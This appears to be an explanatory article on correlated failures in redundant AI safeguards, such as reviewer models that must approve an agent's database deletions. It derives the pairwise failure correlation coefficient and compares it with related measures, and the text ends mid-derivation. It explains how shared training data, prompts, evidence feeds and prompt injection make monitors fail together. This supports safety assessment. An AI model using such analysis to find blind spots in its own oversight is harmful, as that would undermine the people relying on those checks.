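# Common-mode failure in redundant AI systems and the pairwise failure correlation coefficient

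## Redundancy, shared failures and the two limiting cases

A redundant system gives several components the same job so that one can cover for another when it fails. Aircraft carry spare flight computers for this reason. AI developers do something similar when they have several language models vote on an answer, have a second model check code that the first one wrote, or use several safeguards to stop a model from carrying out a harmful act. The benefit depends on the components failing on different occasions. When they fail on the same occasion for a shared reason, engineers call this common-mode failure. The pairwise failure correlation coefficient, usually between 0 and 1, measures how far the failures of two components coincide.

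Suppose a company uses software agents to manage its servers. Before an agent may delete a copy of a database, three language models each read the request and some monitoring data, then approve or reject the request. The three models are the system's components, and each request is a demand, meaning an input on which the system has to give a correct result. If each model wrongly approves one in ten of the harmful requests, those that would destroy data still in use, then its failure probability, p, on those requests is 0.1. The value of p depends on both the model and the mix of requests.

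The benefit of using three models depends on how the company combines their answers. If a single rejection stops the deletion, a harmful request gets through only when all three models approve it. This is a one-out-of-N system, with N = 3, which works as long as at least one component works. If the majority decides, the system is a two-out-of-three vote, which fails when at least two models fail. If the models fail independently, the first rule lets through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the harmful requests, and the vote lets through 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The first rule also blocks more harmless requests, because one mistaken rejection is enough. If each model wrongly rejects a tenth of those, again independently, the rule blocks 27 per cent of legitimate deletions. If the three models make their mistakes on exactly the same requests, either rule lets through one harmful request in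 ten, the same as a single model.

### Common-mode and common-cause failure

The terms "common-cause failure" and "common-mode failure" come from engineering, where standards define them somewhat differently. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in its glossary of nuclear safety terms, defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more structures, systems or components due to a single event or cause, such as a design deficiency, a maintenance error or a natural phenomenon. Common-mode failure is the narrower term in the IAEA's usage, because the components must also fail in the same manner. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adds that a common cause affects items that would otherwise be considered independent, and so makes redundancy less effective. An ISO definition, which the IADC Lexicon's *Common Mode Failures* reproduces, requires only that items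 fail in the same way, even if the causes differ. The confusion is old, and *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, reported that the term meant different things to different people.

In redundant AI systems, common-mode failure is usefully defined as several components failing on the same request because they share a weakness or a cause. The distinction between mode and cause matters little when a model can only approve or reject, since each request then has only one wrong answer. The shared reason matters because components can also fail together by chance. Two independent models that each fail with probability p = 0.1 will both fail on about one request in a hundred without any common cause.

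Software is more exposed to common-mode failure than most hardware. Two identical valves seldom wear out at the same moment, so the second can take over when the first fails. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) point out in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, written for the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, that identical copies of a program with identical inputs give no protection against a fault in the program. One of their documented cases is the maiden flight of the Ariane 5 launcher on 4 June 1996. Two inertial reference systems, which supply a rocket with its position and attitude, ran in parallel with the same hardware and software. A number overflowed in the active unit, and the unit shut down, as its designers had intended. The backup had shut down a moment earlier for the same reason. According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the launcher veered off its path, broke up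 and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. Shutting down a faulty unit is sensible if the fault is confined to that unit, but this fault was in the program both units ran, so adding more copies would not have helped.

A long record without a shared failure does not rule one out. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously at touchdown in Taipei, and the crew stopped the aircraft by manual braking about 30 feet before the end of the runway. By then the software had been used for more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other known occurrence of the problem.

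Ashmore and colleagues also describe a redundant design that worked. The Airbus A320 has four control and monitoring computers, of two dissimilar types from different manufacturers, and any one of the four can control the aircraft. An air-conditioning failure once coincided with a batch of substandard parts, and both computers of one type stopped working, but the other type took over. Diversity prevented a total failure in this case, but the fault was in hardware and the common cause affected only some of the components.

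Modelling of these failures developed around nuclear power, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, put the nuclear industry at the forefront of the methods. Risk assessments of nuclear plants had found common-cause failures to be major contributors to risk. Software researchers studied the problem in N-version programming, where separate teams write programs to one specification and a voter combines the outputs. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, traces the line from this work to AI. Eckhardt and Lee explained in theory that separately developed versions need not fail independently, because some inputs are difficult for all of them. Knight and Leveson found the effect in 27 programs, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports it again for programs written by AI agents. The software research is more relevant to redundant AI systems, since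 a model, like a program, fails because of what is in the input rather than from wear.

### What AI components can share

Training data is the hardest thing to keep separate. Competing companies train their models on much the same public text and code, so a mistake that is common in that material can turn up in all of them. Ghanem argues that a model that has learned to treat an insecure pattern as normal code will tend to write it, and that a second model with the same training will tend to pass it in review. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62 per cent were vulnerable and that the models made broadly the same errors. This evidence is only suggestive, because models can make the same kinds of error at the same rate but on different tasks. An attacker who plants corrupted examples in a public source may also reach every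 model that learns from it.

Failures are more strongly correlated when components share a base model. Developers often make several specialised models by further training one set of weights, or train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The resulting models inherit the original's weaknesses, and an adversarial input (one an attacker has crafted to cause an error) that works on one model can often work on a related one. In the extreme case, the three reviewers in the database example are copies of one model, so a fault in its tokenizer, the program that splits text into the units a model reads, affects all three at once.

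Components from one supplier have usually gone through the same safety training and evaluations, so any gap in these affects all of them. Buying from several suppliers removes this link, but the models' training data still overlaps. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models from different providers pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, so the number of providers is a poor measure of how many independent opinions there are. Ghanem raises a similar problem with verification standards. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, calls for the checker to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer, but two organisations can meet all three conditions and still license the same model.

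The specification states what the components are supposed to do, so if it is wrong, all the components that follow it correctly will fail. Suppose a company's policy defines an unused database copy as one that nobody has queried for a day. Three excellent reviewers who follow the policy will approve deleting a copy that the accounts department needs once a week. Ashmore and colleagues identify incorrect requirements as a problem that N-version programming cannot solve. An unclear specification can also undermine independence. When Boeing developed the 7J7, whose flight controls led to those of the 777, its separate programming teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that Boeing judged they were no longer independent in any useful sense.

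A shared prompt also makes reviewers more likely to fail together, though on a smaller scale. Developers commonly give every reviewer the same standing instructions, and an ambiguous sentence in them can make all the reviewers misread it in the same way. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read, is also more likely to work on every reviewer if their shared instructions are worded in a way that leaves them vulnerable to it.

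Components can also fail together because they rely on the same evidence. Three models with different training, suppliers and prompts may all approve a harmful deletion because their shared monitoring feed has stopped updating and shows no traffic. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, build a theory around this case. They count the smallest number of root faults that together reach enough reviewers to authorise an action. If three approvals out of five suffice, and one stale feed reaches three reviewers, the count is 1. Adding reviewers can never raise the count while the threshold stays at three. The count also depends on how far back one traces the evidence. Two reviewers who query different interfaces appear to need two faults to mislead them both, but one is enough if both interfaces read from the same database.

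Contrary to common practice, He and Yu conclude that using one model three times on separate evidence can be safer than using three different models on one feed. They acknowledge that this holds only when faults in the evidence are considered alone, because a weakness in the shared model would reach all three reviewers. Their results are theorems about a map of dependencies, supported by simulations. A fault can also reach a reviewer without causing it to fail, since the reviewer may detect that the feed is stale. The count therefore shows where coincident failures can come from, but not how probable they are.

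Unlike evidence, which a component seeks out, an upstream input is given to it, either as the demand itself or as the output of an earlier stage, such as a false premise that a planning agent passes to every reviewer. On 28 August 2023 a single flight plan stopped the automatic processing of flight plans at NATS, the UK's air traffic control provider, for six hours. The plan combined six attributes, including two different waypoints with the same name, and the software would have handled it normally if any one of the six had been absent. The primary system could not process the plan and went into maintenance mode. Computer Weekly reported that the backup applied the same logic to the same plan, with the same result. The system had handled over 15 million plans in the previous five years. This plan was in a valid format, and the fault was logic that the manufacturer had left out of the code,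 so stopping both machines required both a shared input and shared software.

### The two limits

How much a shared weakness raises the risk depends on how often the safeguards fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate both extremes with an example of defence in depth, the practice of stacking several safeguards that are each meant to be sufficient alone. In the example, ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1 replace a single one that fails with probability 0.01, and harm occurs only if all ten fail. If they fail independently, the probability of harm is 0.1^10, or 0.0000000001. If they always fail together, it is 0.1, which is the same as with only one of the ten and ten times the risk with the original safeguard.

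The two answers differ by a factor of a billion, although each safeguard has the same failure probability in both cases. Testing the safeguards one at a time therefore cannot distinguish the cases. Dung and Mai are describing whole alignment techniques, such as training on human feedback, so their 0.1 is the chance that a technique does not provide safety at all, rather than an error rate over many requests. The same arithmetic applies to components that face repeated demands.

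Even a small share of common-cause failures removes most of the benefit of redundancy. In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, the NASA engineer Harry Jones (2025) points out that no amount of redundancy can push a system's failure probability below the probability of a common cause that disables everything. He estimates that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures. In the example, where each safeguard fails with probability 0.1, all of them would then fail together with probability 0.01. If they otherwise fail independently, two safeguards give a risk of about 0.018, three give 0.011, and ten give 0.010. Ten safeguards are therefore about as reliable as the single one they replaced. The last seven add almost nothing, which fits Jones's remark that more than two or three identical units seldom help much. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction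 of failures a beta factor. Jones's value of a tenth is a rule of thumb from conventional engineering, and AI components may well share more of their failures.

The pairwise coefficient is meant to measure where a real system falls between these limits. It is 0 when two components fail independently and 1 when they fail on exactly the same demands. If each component fails on a demand with probability p = 0.1, the chance that both fail is 0.01 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

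Redundant components can in principle fail together less often than independent ones would, which makes the coefficient negative. Ten components with p = 0.1, for example, could each fail on a different tenth of the demands, so that no two ever failed together. Littlewood and Miller showed that deliberately using different development methods can beat independence, at least in theory. Ghanem also uses the letter rho, but for the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate that independence predicts, so a value of 1 means that the failures are independent.

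## The coefficient for two components

An assessor can compute the pairwise coefficient from a record of which demands each component failed on. Suppose the company with the database agents tests two reviewers, A and B, on the same 10,000 harmful deletion requests. Each reviewer wrongly approves 100 of them, so the failure probability p is 0.01 for both. Both reviewers approve 20 of the same requests, which leaves 80 that only A approves, 80 that only B approves and 9,820 that both reject. If the reviewers failed independently, they would both approve about one request in the test.

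Each result is coded as 1 if the component failed and 0 if it did not. The coefficient, rho, is the Pearson correlation between A's results and B's, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) uses this definition for the successive stages of a security agent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses the same quantity for pairs of AI agents, under its usual statistical name, the phi coefficient.

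### From the coefficient to the joint failure probability

The average of A's column is its failure probability, p. Squaring a one or a zero changes nothing, so the column's variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). B's column has the same variance, so the product of the two standard deviations is also p(1 − p). Multiplying A's entry by B's gives 1 only if both failed, which means that the average of these products is the joint failure probability, q. The covariance is the average product minus the product of the averages, q − p². This is the amount by which joint failures exceed the rate that independence predicts. The coefficient is therefore

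rho = (q − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

and rearranging gives the joint failure probability:

q = p² + rho × p(1 − p).

In the test of the two reviewers, q is 0.002, so rho = 0.0019 / 0.0099, or about 0.19.

The same formula is a weighted average of the two limiting cases, p² for independent failures and p for identical ones:

q = (1 − rho) × p² + rho × p.

A value of rho between 0 and 1 can be pictured as B copying A's result on a randomly chosen fraction rho of the demands and deciding independently on the rest. This gives the right joint probability, but it is not evidence that B actually copies A. Two reviewers that find the same few requests very difficult could have the same coefficient. The ambiguity doesn't matter for a system of two components, because the two failure probabilities and rho together determine how often both fail, only A fails, only B fails and neither fails. Pohle, Dimitriadis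 and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, note that this is peculiar to yes-or-no variables, since a single number usually cannot capture the whole relationship between two quantities. With a third component, the failure probabilities and pairwise coefficients no longer determine how often each combination of failures occurs.

Dividing q by p gives the probability that B fails on a demand where A has failed:

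P(B fails given A fails) = p + rho(1 − p).

This form is often the easiest to reason with, because a backup matters only on the demands where the other component fails. For the two reviewers it gives 0.2, which matches the 20 shared failures among A's 100. The table below gives results for other values of rho when each component fails on one demand in a hundred.

| rho | Joint failure probability | P(B fails given A fails) | Improvement over one component |
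|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 times |
| 0.1 | 0.00109 | 0.109 | 9.2 times |
| 0.5 | 0.00505 | 0.505 | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | none |

A coefficient of 0.1 removes most of the benefit of the second component, although most fields would consider it a weak correlation. The second component would reduce the failure probability a hundredfold if failures were independent, but at this coefficient it reduces it only ninefold. Even a coefficient of 0.01 roughly doubles the joint failure probability, from 0.0001 to 0.0002. In a test of 10,000 requests, that raises the expected number of joint failures from one to two, a difference no assessor could detect.

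When rho is positive, q is also never less than rho × p, so adding a second component of equal quality can reduce the failure probability by at most a factor of 1/rho. At rho = 0.1 the limit is a factor of ten, however good the components are. Suppose the developers improve both reviewers until each fails on one harmful request in 10,000, and rho stays at 0.1. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one request in a hundred million, but the formula gives about one in 100,000, a thousand times as many. The coefficient might change as the reviewers improve, since the remaining failures could be more or less widely shared than the ones the developers removed.

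Bhardwaj and colleagues measured a coefficient of 0.916, near the top of the scale, for two instances of one language model working on the same tasks. Both instances failed on 90 per cent of the tasks where at least one failed. If the two failed equally often, a backup instance would succeed on about one in twenty of the tasks the first instance failed.

### Components with different failure probabilities

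Redundant components seldom have exactly the same failure probability, particularly if a company pairs an expensive model with a cheap one. If A fails with probability pA and B with probability pB, the formula becomes

q = pA × pB + rho × √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB)).

With unequal components, rho can no longer reach 1. Pohle and colleagues prove that it equals 1 only if the two events coincide, and two components cannot fail on exactly the same demands if one of them fails more often. The joint failure probability can be no larger than the failure probability of the better component, and this sets the highest possible coefficient. If A is the better component, then

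largest possible rho = √(pA(1 − pB) / (pB(1 − pA))),

an expression that *Characterization of multivariate Bernoulli distributions with given margins* (2017) derives along with the corresponding lower limit.

The coefficient can be low even when the weaker component shares every failure of the stronger one. Suppose a strong reviewer fails on 1 per cent of harmful requests and a weak one fails on 10 per cent, including every request that defeats the strong one. The joint failure probability is then 0.01, so adding the weak reviewer catches no more harmful requests, yet rho is only about 0.30. With failure probabilities of 0.001 and 0.1, complete overlap gives a coefficient of just 0.09.

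Putting such a coefficient into the formula for equal components adds a further error, which can go in either direction. If the assessor uses p = 0.01 for both reviewers and rho = 0.30, the result is 0.003, less than a third of the true joint failure probability. If the assessor uses the average failure probability, 0.055, the result is about 0.019, which is impossible because the strong reviewer fails on only 1 per cent of requests.

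Complete overlap can easily arise by accident. Li considers two classifiers, the first of which places network traffic in a broad category, such as a denial-of-service attack, while the second names the particular technique. Each returns a set of possible answers and fails if the true answer is missing from its set. If the sets are consistent, the second classifier must fail whenever the first does, because if the second set contained the right technique, the first would contain the right category. Li proves that the coefficient then equals the limit above. A high coefficient here results from the relationship between the labels, so replacing one of the models would not lower it as long as the answers stayed consistent.

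Pohle and colleagues think this limit makes the coefficient unsuitable as a measure of dependence. They cite the 1892–93 smallpox epidemic in Leicester, in which 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients died, compared with 2 of 199 vaccinated patients. The connection between vaccination and survival is strong, but the coefficient is 0.23. Far fewer patients died than were unvaccinated, so the coefficient could not have exceeded 0.28. Pohle and colleagues argue that it measures how close two events are to being the same event, and they recommend other measures for dependence.

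The criticism is right about how people read the coefficient, but it applies less to calculations that use it. Given rho and the two failure probabilities, the general formula gives the exact joint failure probability, even when rho is small. Problems arise when someone quotes rho alone or applies it to a pair with different failure probabilities. An assessor should therefore report rho with both failure probabilities and the largest value of rho that those probabilities allow.

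### Why the scale usually starts at zero

A correlation can in general be as low as −1, but rare failures leave little room for negative values. The joint failure probability cannot fall below zero, and setting q = 0 in the formula for equal components gives

lowest possible rho = −p / (1 − p).

*Bernoulli Correlations and Cut Polytopes* gives a complete version of this limit, which has a different form when p is greater than one half.

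In this 2017 paper's example, p is 0.75 and the coefficient's lowest possible value is −1/3, because two components that each fail on three quarters of the demands must fail together on at least half of them. For components that rarely fail, the lowest possible value is close to zero, at −0.11 for p = 0.1 and −0.01 for p = 0.01.

Starting the scale at zero therefore introduces very little error for a redundant pair with rare failures. If two components never fail together, an assessor who assumes independence errs on the safe side, overstating the joint failure probability by p², which is 0.0001 at p = 0.01.

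Negative coefficients matter more when the components fail often. Suppose two filters each miss 30 per cent of adversarial prompts. If their failures were independent, both would miss 9 per cent of the prompts. If they never missed the same prompt, their coefficient would be −0.43. A developer who has trained the filters to specialise in different attacks has good reason to measure the coefficient instead of assuming it is zero.

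Independent components can also produce negative estimates by chance. Replacing these estimates with zero before averaging over many pairs makes the average too high. Li obtained a few negative values on one of two network-traffic datasets and left them as they were.

### The beta factor

Engineers who assess hardware more often use the beta factor, which is the share of a component's failure rate due to common-cause events. The model assumes that these events fail the whole redundant group and that the component's other failures are independent. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, attribute the model to Fleming and describe it as still the default for common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital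 Instrumentation* (2022), which deals with control systems in nuclear plants, also allows the beta factor to be a share of failure probability. That version suits AI components because p is a probability per demand.

Beta is a claim about causes, whereas rho only records outcomes, so the two numbers differ even for the same pair. To convert one into the other, suppose that on any demand a shared cause fails both components with probability beta × p. If the shared cause is absent, each component may still fail for reasons of its own, independently of the other. Let s be the probability that a component escapes its own causes of failure. It works only if it escapes these and the shared cause, so

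(1 − beta × p) × s = 1 − p.

Both components work if the shared cause is absent and each escapes its own causes. The probability of this is (1 − beta × p) × s², which equals (1 − p)² / (1 − beta × p). Independent components would both work with probability (1 − p)². The difference between these two probabilities is the covariance, and it is the same for successes as for failures. Dividing it by p(1 − p) gives

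rho = beta(1 − p) / (1 − beta × p).

When failures are rare, beta and rho are nearly equal. With beta = 0.1, rho is 0.099 at p = 0.01 and 0.072 at p = 0.3. A failure probability of 0.3 would be unrealistic for a valve, but in one of the systems that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested, agents running the same model each failed on 39 per cent of tasks. Even at p = 0.3, using beta in place of rho makes only a modest difference, giving a joint failure probability of 0.111 instead of the correct 0.105.

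A more serious mistake is to treat the fraction of failures that two components share as beta. In the example with p = 0.3, B fails on 35 per cent of the demands where A fails, but the shared cause accounts for only 10 per cent of A's failures. The other shared failures are coincidences, which are common when both components fail often. At p = 0.01 the shared fraction is about 11 per cent, so the mistake does little harm. An engineer used to reliable hardware could easily make the same mistake with language models, where it would matter.

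Converting a measured rho into a beta factor also needs care, because the formula gives a beta even when there is no shared cause. For example, two reviewers may fail together more often than chance predicts because both struggle with long requests, even though no single event fails them both. The resulting beta matches how often this pair fails together, but this is not evidence for the model's assumption that the same events would fail every other component in a larger group. Lagos and Ávila avoid that assumption with a pairwise beta factor, defined as the share of a component's failure rate due to events that also fail one particular other component.

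### When a single failure is enough

All these calculations of joint failure suit a system that fails only if both components fail, which engineers call a parallel system. Many AI systems have the opposite structure. In Li's security agent, one step classifies network traffic and the next identifies the type of attack, and the result is wrong if either step fails. This is a series system. Its failure probability, for two components with the same p, is

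2p − q = 2p − p² − rho × p(1 − p).

The rho term is subtracted here, so a positive correlation lowers the failure probability. Li gives an example with p = 0.05 and rho = 0.298, the average coefficient in the experiments. Compared with independence, the probability that at least one step fails drops from 0.0975 to 0.0833. The probability that both fail rises from 0.0025 to 0.0167, more than six times as high.

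Both changes occur because a positive correlation concentrates the failures on fewer demands, even though each component still fails on a fraction p of all demands. In a pipeline, a second failure on a demand that is already lost does no further damage. But a backup helps only on demands where the other component fails, so it loses its value if it fails on those demands too.

The effect can surprise even specialists. In *Frequently Asked Question*, a help page from the safety-engineering firm exida, a user asks why raising the beta factor lowered the calculated failure probability of a "two-out-of-two" arrangement. This arrangement needs both channels to work, so for this purpose it is a series system, despite having two channels for one job.

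When failures are positively correlated, the usual practice of multiplying probabilities is therefore safe for components in series but unsafe for redundant ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that for two components in series, the product of the reliabilities falls short of the true reliability by exactly the covariance, so a positively correlated system is more reliable than calculated. For a redundant pair, multiplying the failure probabilities understates the risk by the same amount, but the relative error is much larger. At p = 0.01, moving from independence to complete overlap roughly halves a series system's failure probability, from 0.0199 to 0.01, but multiplies a parallel system's by a hundred.

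Two reviewers who can each block a deletion form both a parallel system for harmful requests and a series system for legitimate ones. Suppose each reviewer misjudges 10 per cent of each kind of request. If their errors are independent, the reviewers let through 1 per cent of harmful requests and block 19 per cent of legitimate ones. If rho = 0.5 for both kinds of error, they let through 5.5 per cent and block 14.5 per cent.

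The assessor must therefore determine which structure applies to each kind of error before choosing a value for rho. The coefficient for wrong approvals may differ from the one for wrong rejections. A high rho is a cautious assumption for harmful requests but an optimistic one for legitimate requests, where the cautious choice is zero, or a negative value if the reviewers tend to object to different things. If the company changed its rule so that blocking a deletion took two rejections, the structures would swap, and a positive correlation would reduce the number of harmful deletions.

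## What a measured coefficient records

A measured coefficient summarises four counts: the number of demands on which both components failed, only A failed, only B failed, and neither failed. Other statistics summarise the same counts, and research papers use the words "correlation" and "similarity" for several of them. An assessor who uses a published value needs to know which statistic it is, because only rho can be used in the formula for the joint failure probability.

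Suppose the company with the database agents also has two language models, A and B, diagnose server faults. Each demand describes a fault and lists four possible causes, one of which is correct. The company tests both models on the same 1,000 faults, with these results:

| | B wrong | B right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| A right | 50 | 900 | 950 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

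Model A fails on 5 per cent of the faults, B on 8 per cent, and both on 3 per cent. If they failed independently, both would fail on 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004 of the faults, so the covariance is 0.03 − 0.004 = 0.026. Dividing this by the product of the standard deviations, √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.08 × 0.92) = 0.0591, gives rho = 0.44. Because B fails more often than A, rho could not have exceeded 0.78.

### Other measures of the same overlap

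| Measure | Value | What it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Rho | 0.44 | How far the two sets of failures coincide |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.43 | Agreement on right and wrong beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible |
| Yule's Q | 0.93 | How much a failure by A raises the odds that B fails |
| P(B fails given A fails) | 0.60 | How often B fails as a backup for A |
| P(A fails given B fails) | 0.375 | How often A fails as a backup for B |
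| Observed and expected shared failures | 30 against 4 | Whether chance could explain the overlap |
| Latent correlation | 0.77 | The correlation of two normal variables assumed to lie behind the failures |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. The models are both right or both wrong on 93 per cent of the faults, and independent models would be expected to agree in this way on 87.8 per cent. Kappa is the extra agreement divided by the maximum possible extra agreement, (0.93 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878) = 0.43. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe this calculation as "error consistency", the term machine-learning researchers use for it.

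Kappa equals rho when the two components have the same failure probability. Otherwise it is closer to zero, so an assessor who uses it in place of rho understates the joint failure probability of a positively correlated pair. The error is trivial for A and B, but it grows with the difference between the components' failure probabilities. In the earlier example, one reviewer failed on 10 per cent of requests and the other on 1 per cent, and the first shared every failure of the second. Rho is 0.30 for that pair and kappa is 0.17. Using kappa in the formula gives a joint failure probability of 0.006 instead of 0.01.

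Yule's Q compares the odds that B is wrong when A is wrong with the odds that B is wrong when A is right. The first are 30 to 20, or 1.5, and the second are 50 to 900, or 0.056. The first figure is 27 times the second, and Q converts this ratio into a number between −1 and 1: (27 − 1) / (27 + 1) = 0.93. Q reaches 1 when one component never fails alone, however different the two failure probabilities are, so it avoids the ceiling that led Pohle and colleagues to reject rho as a measure of dependence. But using Q in the formula would give a joint failure probability of 0.059, or 59 shared failures, which is impossible because A failed only 50 times.

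Multiplying the probability that B fails when A fails by A's failure rate gives the joint failure probability, 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. The conditional probability depends on which system is treated as the backup, and it can make B look like a poor one. B diagnoses only 20 of the 50 faults that A misses, while A diagnoses 50 of the 80 that B misses, but the same 30 faults remain undiagnosed in either arrangement.

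Ghanem uses "rho" for the ratio of observed to expected shared failures, which is 7.5 here. This ratio depends heavily on how many easy demands the test contains. If the company added 9,000 faults that both models diagnosed correctly, the expected number of shared failures would fall from 4 to 0.4 and the ratio would rise from 7.5 to 75. Both conditional probabilities would stay the same, and the true rho would rise only from 0.44 to 0.47. A large ratio is good evidence that the failures are not independent, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much a backup will help.

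A paper may define error correlation in the usual way but report a different measure. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) defines it as the correlation between two models' errors, with each error coded as 1 or 0 for classifiers. But the classifier results it reports are phi-K values. It uses phi-K, which handles both numerical and categorical variables, because Pearson's coefficient can miss non-linear relationships among categories. That reason doesn't apply to fail/no-fail results, where rho and the two failure probabilities fully describe the relationship. Phi-K is a different measure from rho, so its values should not go into the formula.

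### Latent correlation

The latent correlation, which statisticians call the tetrachoric correlation, rests on an assumption about what lies behind each result. Each model has an unobserved variable, roughly how badly it struggles with a fault, and fails when this variable crosses a threshold. The variables follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To match the failure probabilities of 5 and 8 per cent, the thresholds must be 1.64 for A and 1.41 for B. The latent correlation is the correlation between the two variables that also reproduces the 30 shared failures, which is about 0.77. (That this is close to the maximum rho of 0.78 is a coincidence.)

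It is higher than rho because rho depends only on which side of the threshold each model's variable falls. When A's variable is exactly at its threshold, B's is on average 0.77 × 1.64 = 1.27, just short of B's threshold. So A often narrowly fails on a fault that B narrowly gets right, and their results differ even though their unobserved variables are close.

The gap between the latent correlation and rho widens as failures become rarer. A latent correlation of 0.77 corresponds to a rho of about 0.56 for two components that each fail on half of all demands, and about 0.22 for two that each fail on one in a thousand. An assessor who used 0.77 in place of rho in the formula for A and B would predict almost 50 shared failures, nearly all of A's failures. Using rho in a Gaussian model that needs a latent correlation would instead understate the overlap.

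Results from two components cannot confirm that the normal variables exist. The model can fit any table of these results, because it has three adjustable parameters (two thresholds and a correlation) and only three probabilities to match (each component's failure probability and the joint failure probability).

### Failing together and giving the same wrong answer

All these measures record only whether an answer is right or wrong. But when A and B both misdiagnose a fault, they may choose the same wrong cause or different ones. For example, they might choose the same wrong cause for 21 of the 30 faults that both get wrong.

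*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models agree when both err, which is 21/30 = 0.70 here. It excludes questions that either model gets right because two accurate models agree on many questions simply by being correct. The baseline is how often models would agree if they picked at random among the wrong answers, which is a third of the time when there are three wrong answers. The paper puts this baseline at 0.127 for a dataset where most questions had ten options.

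This measure does not show how often both models err. If A and B had shared only 10 failures and given the same wrong answer on 7 of them, it would still be 0.70. Multiplying it by the joint failure probability gives a more useful number, the probability that both models give the same wrong answer, which here is 0.70 × 0.03 = 0.021.

Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), is calculated over all the questions. It has the same form as kappa, (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), but counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. If each model gives one definite answer, A and B agree on 900 + 21 of the 1,000 faults, or 0.921. The expected agreement is the chance that independent models would both be right, 0.95 × 0.92, plus the chance that both would be wrong and pick the same wrong answer, 0.05 × 0.08 × 1/3. This totals 0.875, so CAPA is 0.37.

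CAPA would be 0.44 if the models had chosen the same wrong cause for all 30 shared failures, and 0.20 if they had chosen different wrong causes every time. Rho is 0.44 in both cases. CAPA stays positive even with no shared wrong answers because the models are right on the same faults more often than chance predicts, so a positive CAPA does not by itself show that two models make the same mistakes.

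CAPA can also use the probabilities that a model assigns to the options. The observed agreement is then the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random according to its own probabilities. Goel and colleagues give the example of two models choosing between two options, where one assigns them 49 and 51 per cent and the other assigns 51 and 49. Comparing only their top answers would show complete disagreement, although the models are almost identical. Under this measure, an unsure model does not agree fully even with an exact copy of itself, because two draws from the same distribution can differ.

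These distinctions disappear for reviewers that can only approve or reject, because there is only one wrong answer. Goel and colleagues prove that CAPA reduces to error consistency when there are two options and the probabilities are unavailable.

The relevant measure depends on how the company uses the models. If B is a fallback that takes over when A is known to have failed, only the joint failure probability matters, because any wrong answer from B leaves the fault undiagnosed. If the company detects A's failures by comparing its answers with B's, identical mistakes are more dangerous than different ones. In the example, the models would disagree on 9 of the 30 shared failures, which could alert an engineer, and the other 21 would go unnoticed.

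If A and B choose the same wrong cause and a third model is right, the wrong diagnosis wins the vote two to one. If A and B choose different wrong causes, no diagnosis gets a majority, and the system can pass the fault to an engineer.

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) count a failure whether or not the system detects it. They had critical systems such as flight control in mind, and assumed that nobody could cope with the loss even if it was detected. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* is similarly strict. It counts a program as failed if any of its 241 output bits is wrong, and its simulated votes use only these pass/fail records. Two programs with different wrong outputs can therefore outvote a correct one in the simulation, though a real voter might notice that no two outputs matched.

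Shared wrong answers also matter when one model judges another. Suppose A marks B's diagnoses by comparing them with its own. It marks 921 of them correct: the 900 that both models got right and the 21 on which they made the same mistake. It also rejects 20 correct diagnoses because its own were wrong. B's measured accuracy is 92.1 per cent, close to the true 92 per cent, but only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If B judges A, A's measured accuracy is also 92.1 per cent, although its true accuracy is 95 per cent. Kim and colleagues describe the same two effects in real judge models. Agreement on wrong answers or CAPA is therefore more informative than rho for choosing a judge, but neither can replace rho in calculating joint failure.

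### How difficult demands produce correlation

A and B share far more failures than chance predicts, but this does not mean that they share a supplier, training data or a particular fault. Eckhardt and Lee showed that components built in complete isolation, which fail independently on each demand, still have correlated failures overall if some demands are harder than others.

In one model, building a component is a random draw from all the components that a given process might produce. The difficulty of a demand is the proportion of those components that would fail on it. Two components drawn independently both fail with probability 0.25 on a demand with difficulty 0.5, and with probability 0.0001 on a demand with difficulty 0.01.

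The joint failure probability, q, is the average of these squared difficulties over all demands, and p is the average difficulty. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so

q = p² + Var(difficulty).

Setting this equal to the earlier formula, q = p² + rho × p(1 − p), gives

rho = Var(difficulty) / (p(1 − p)).

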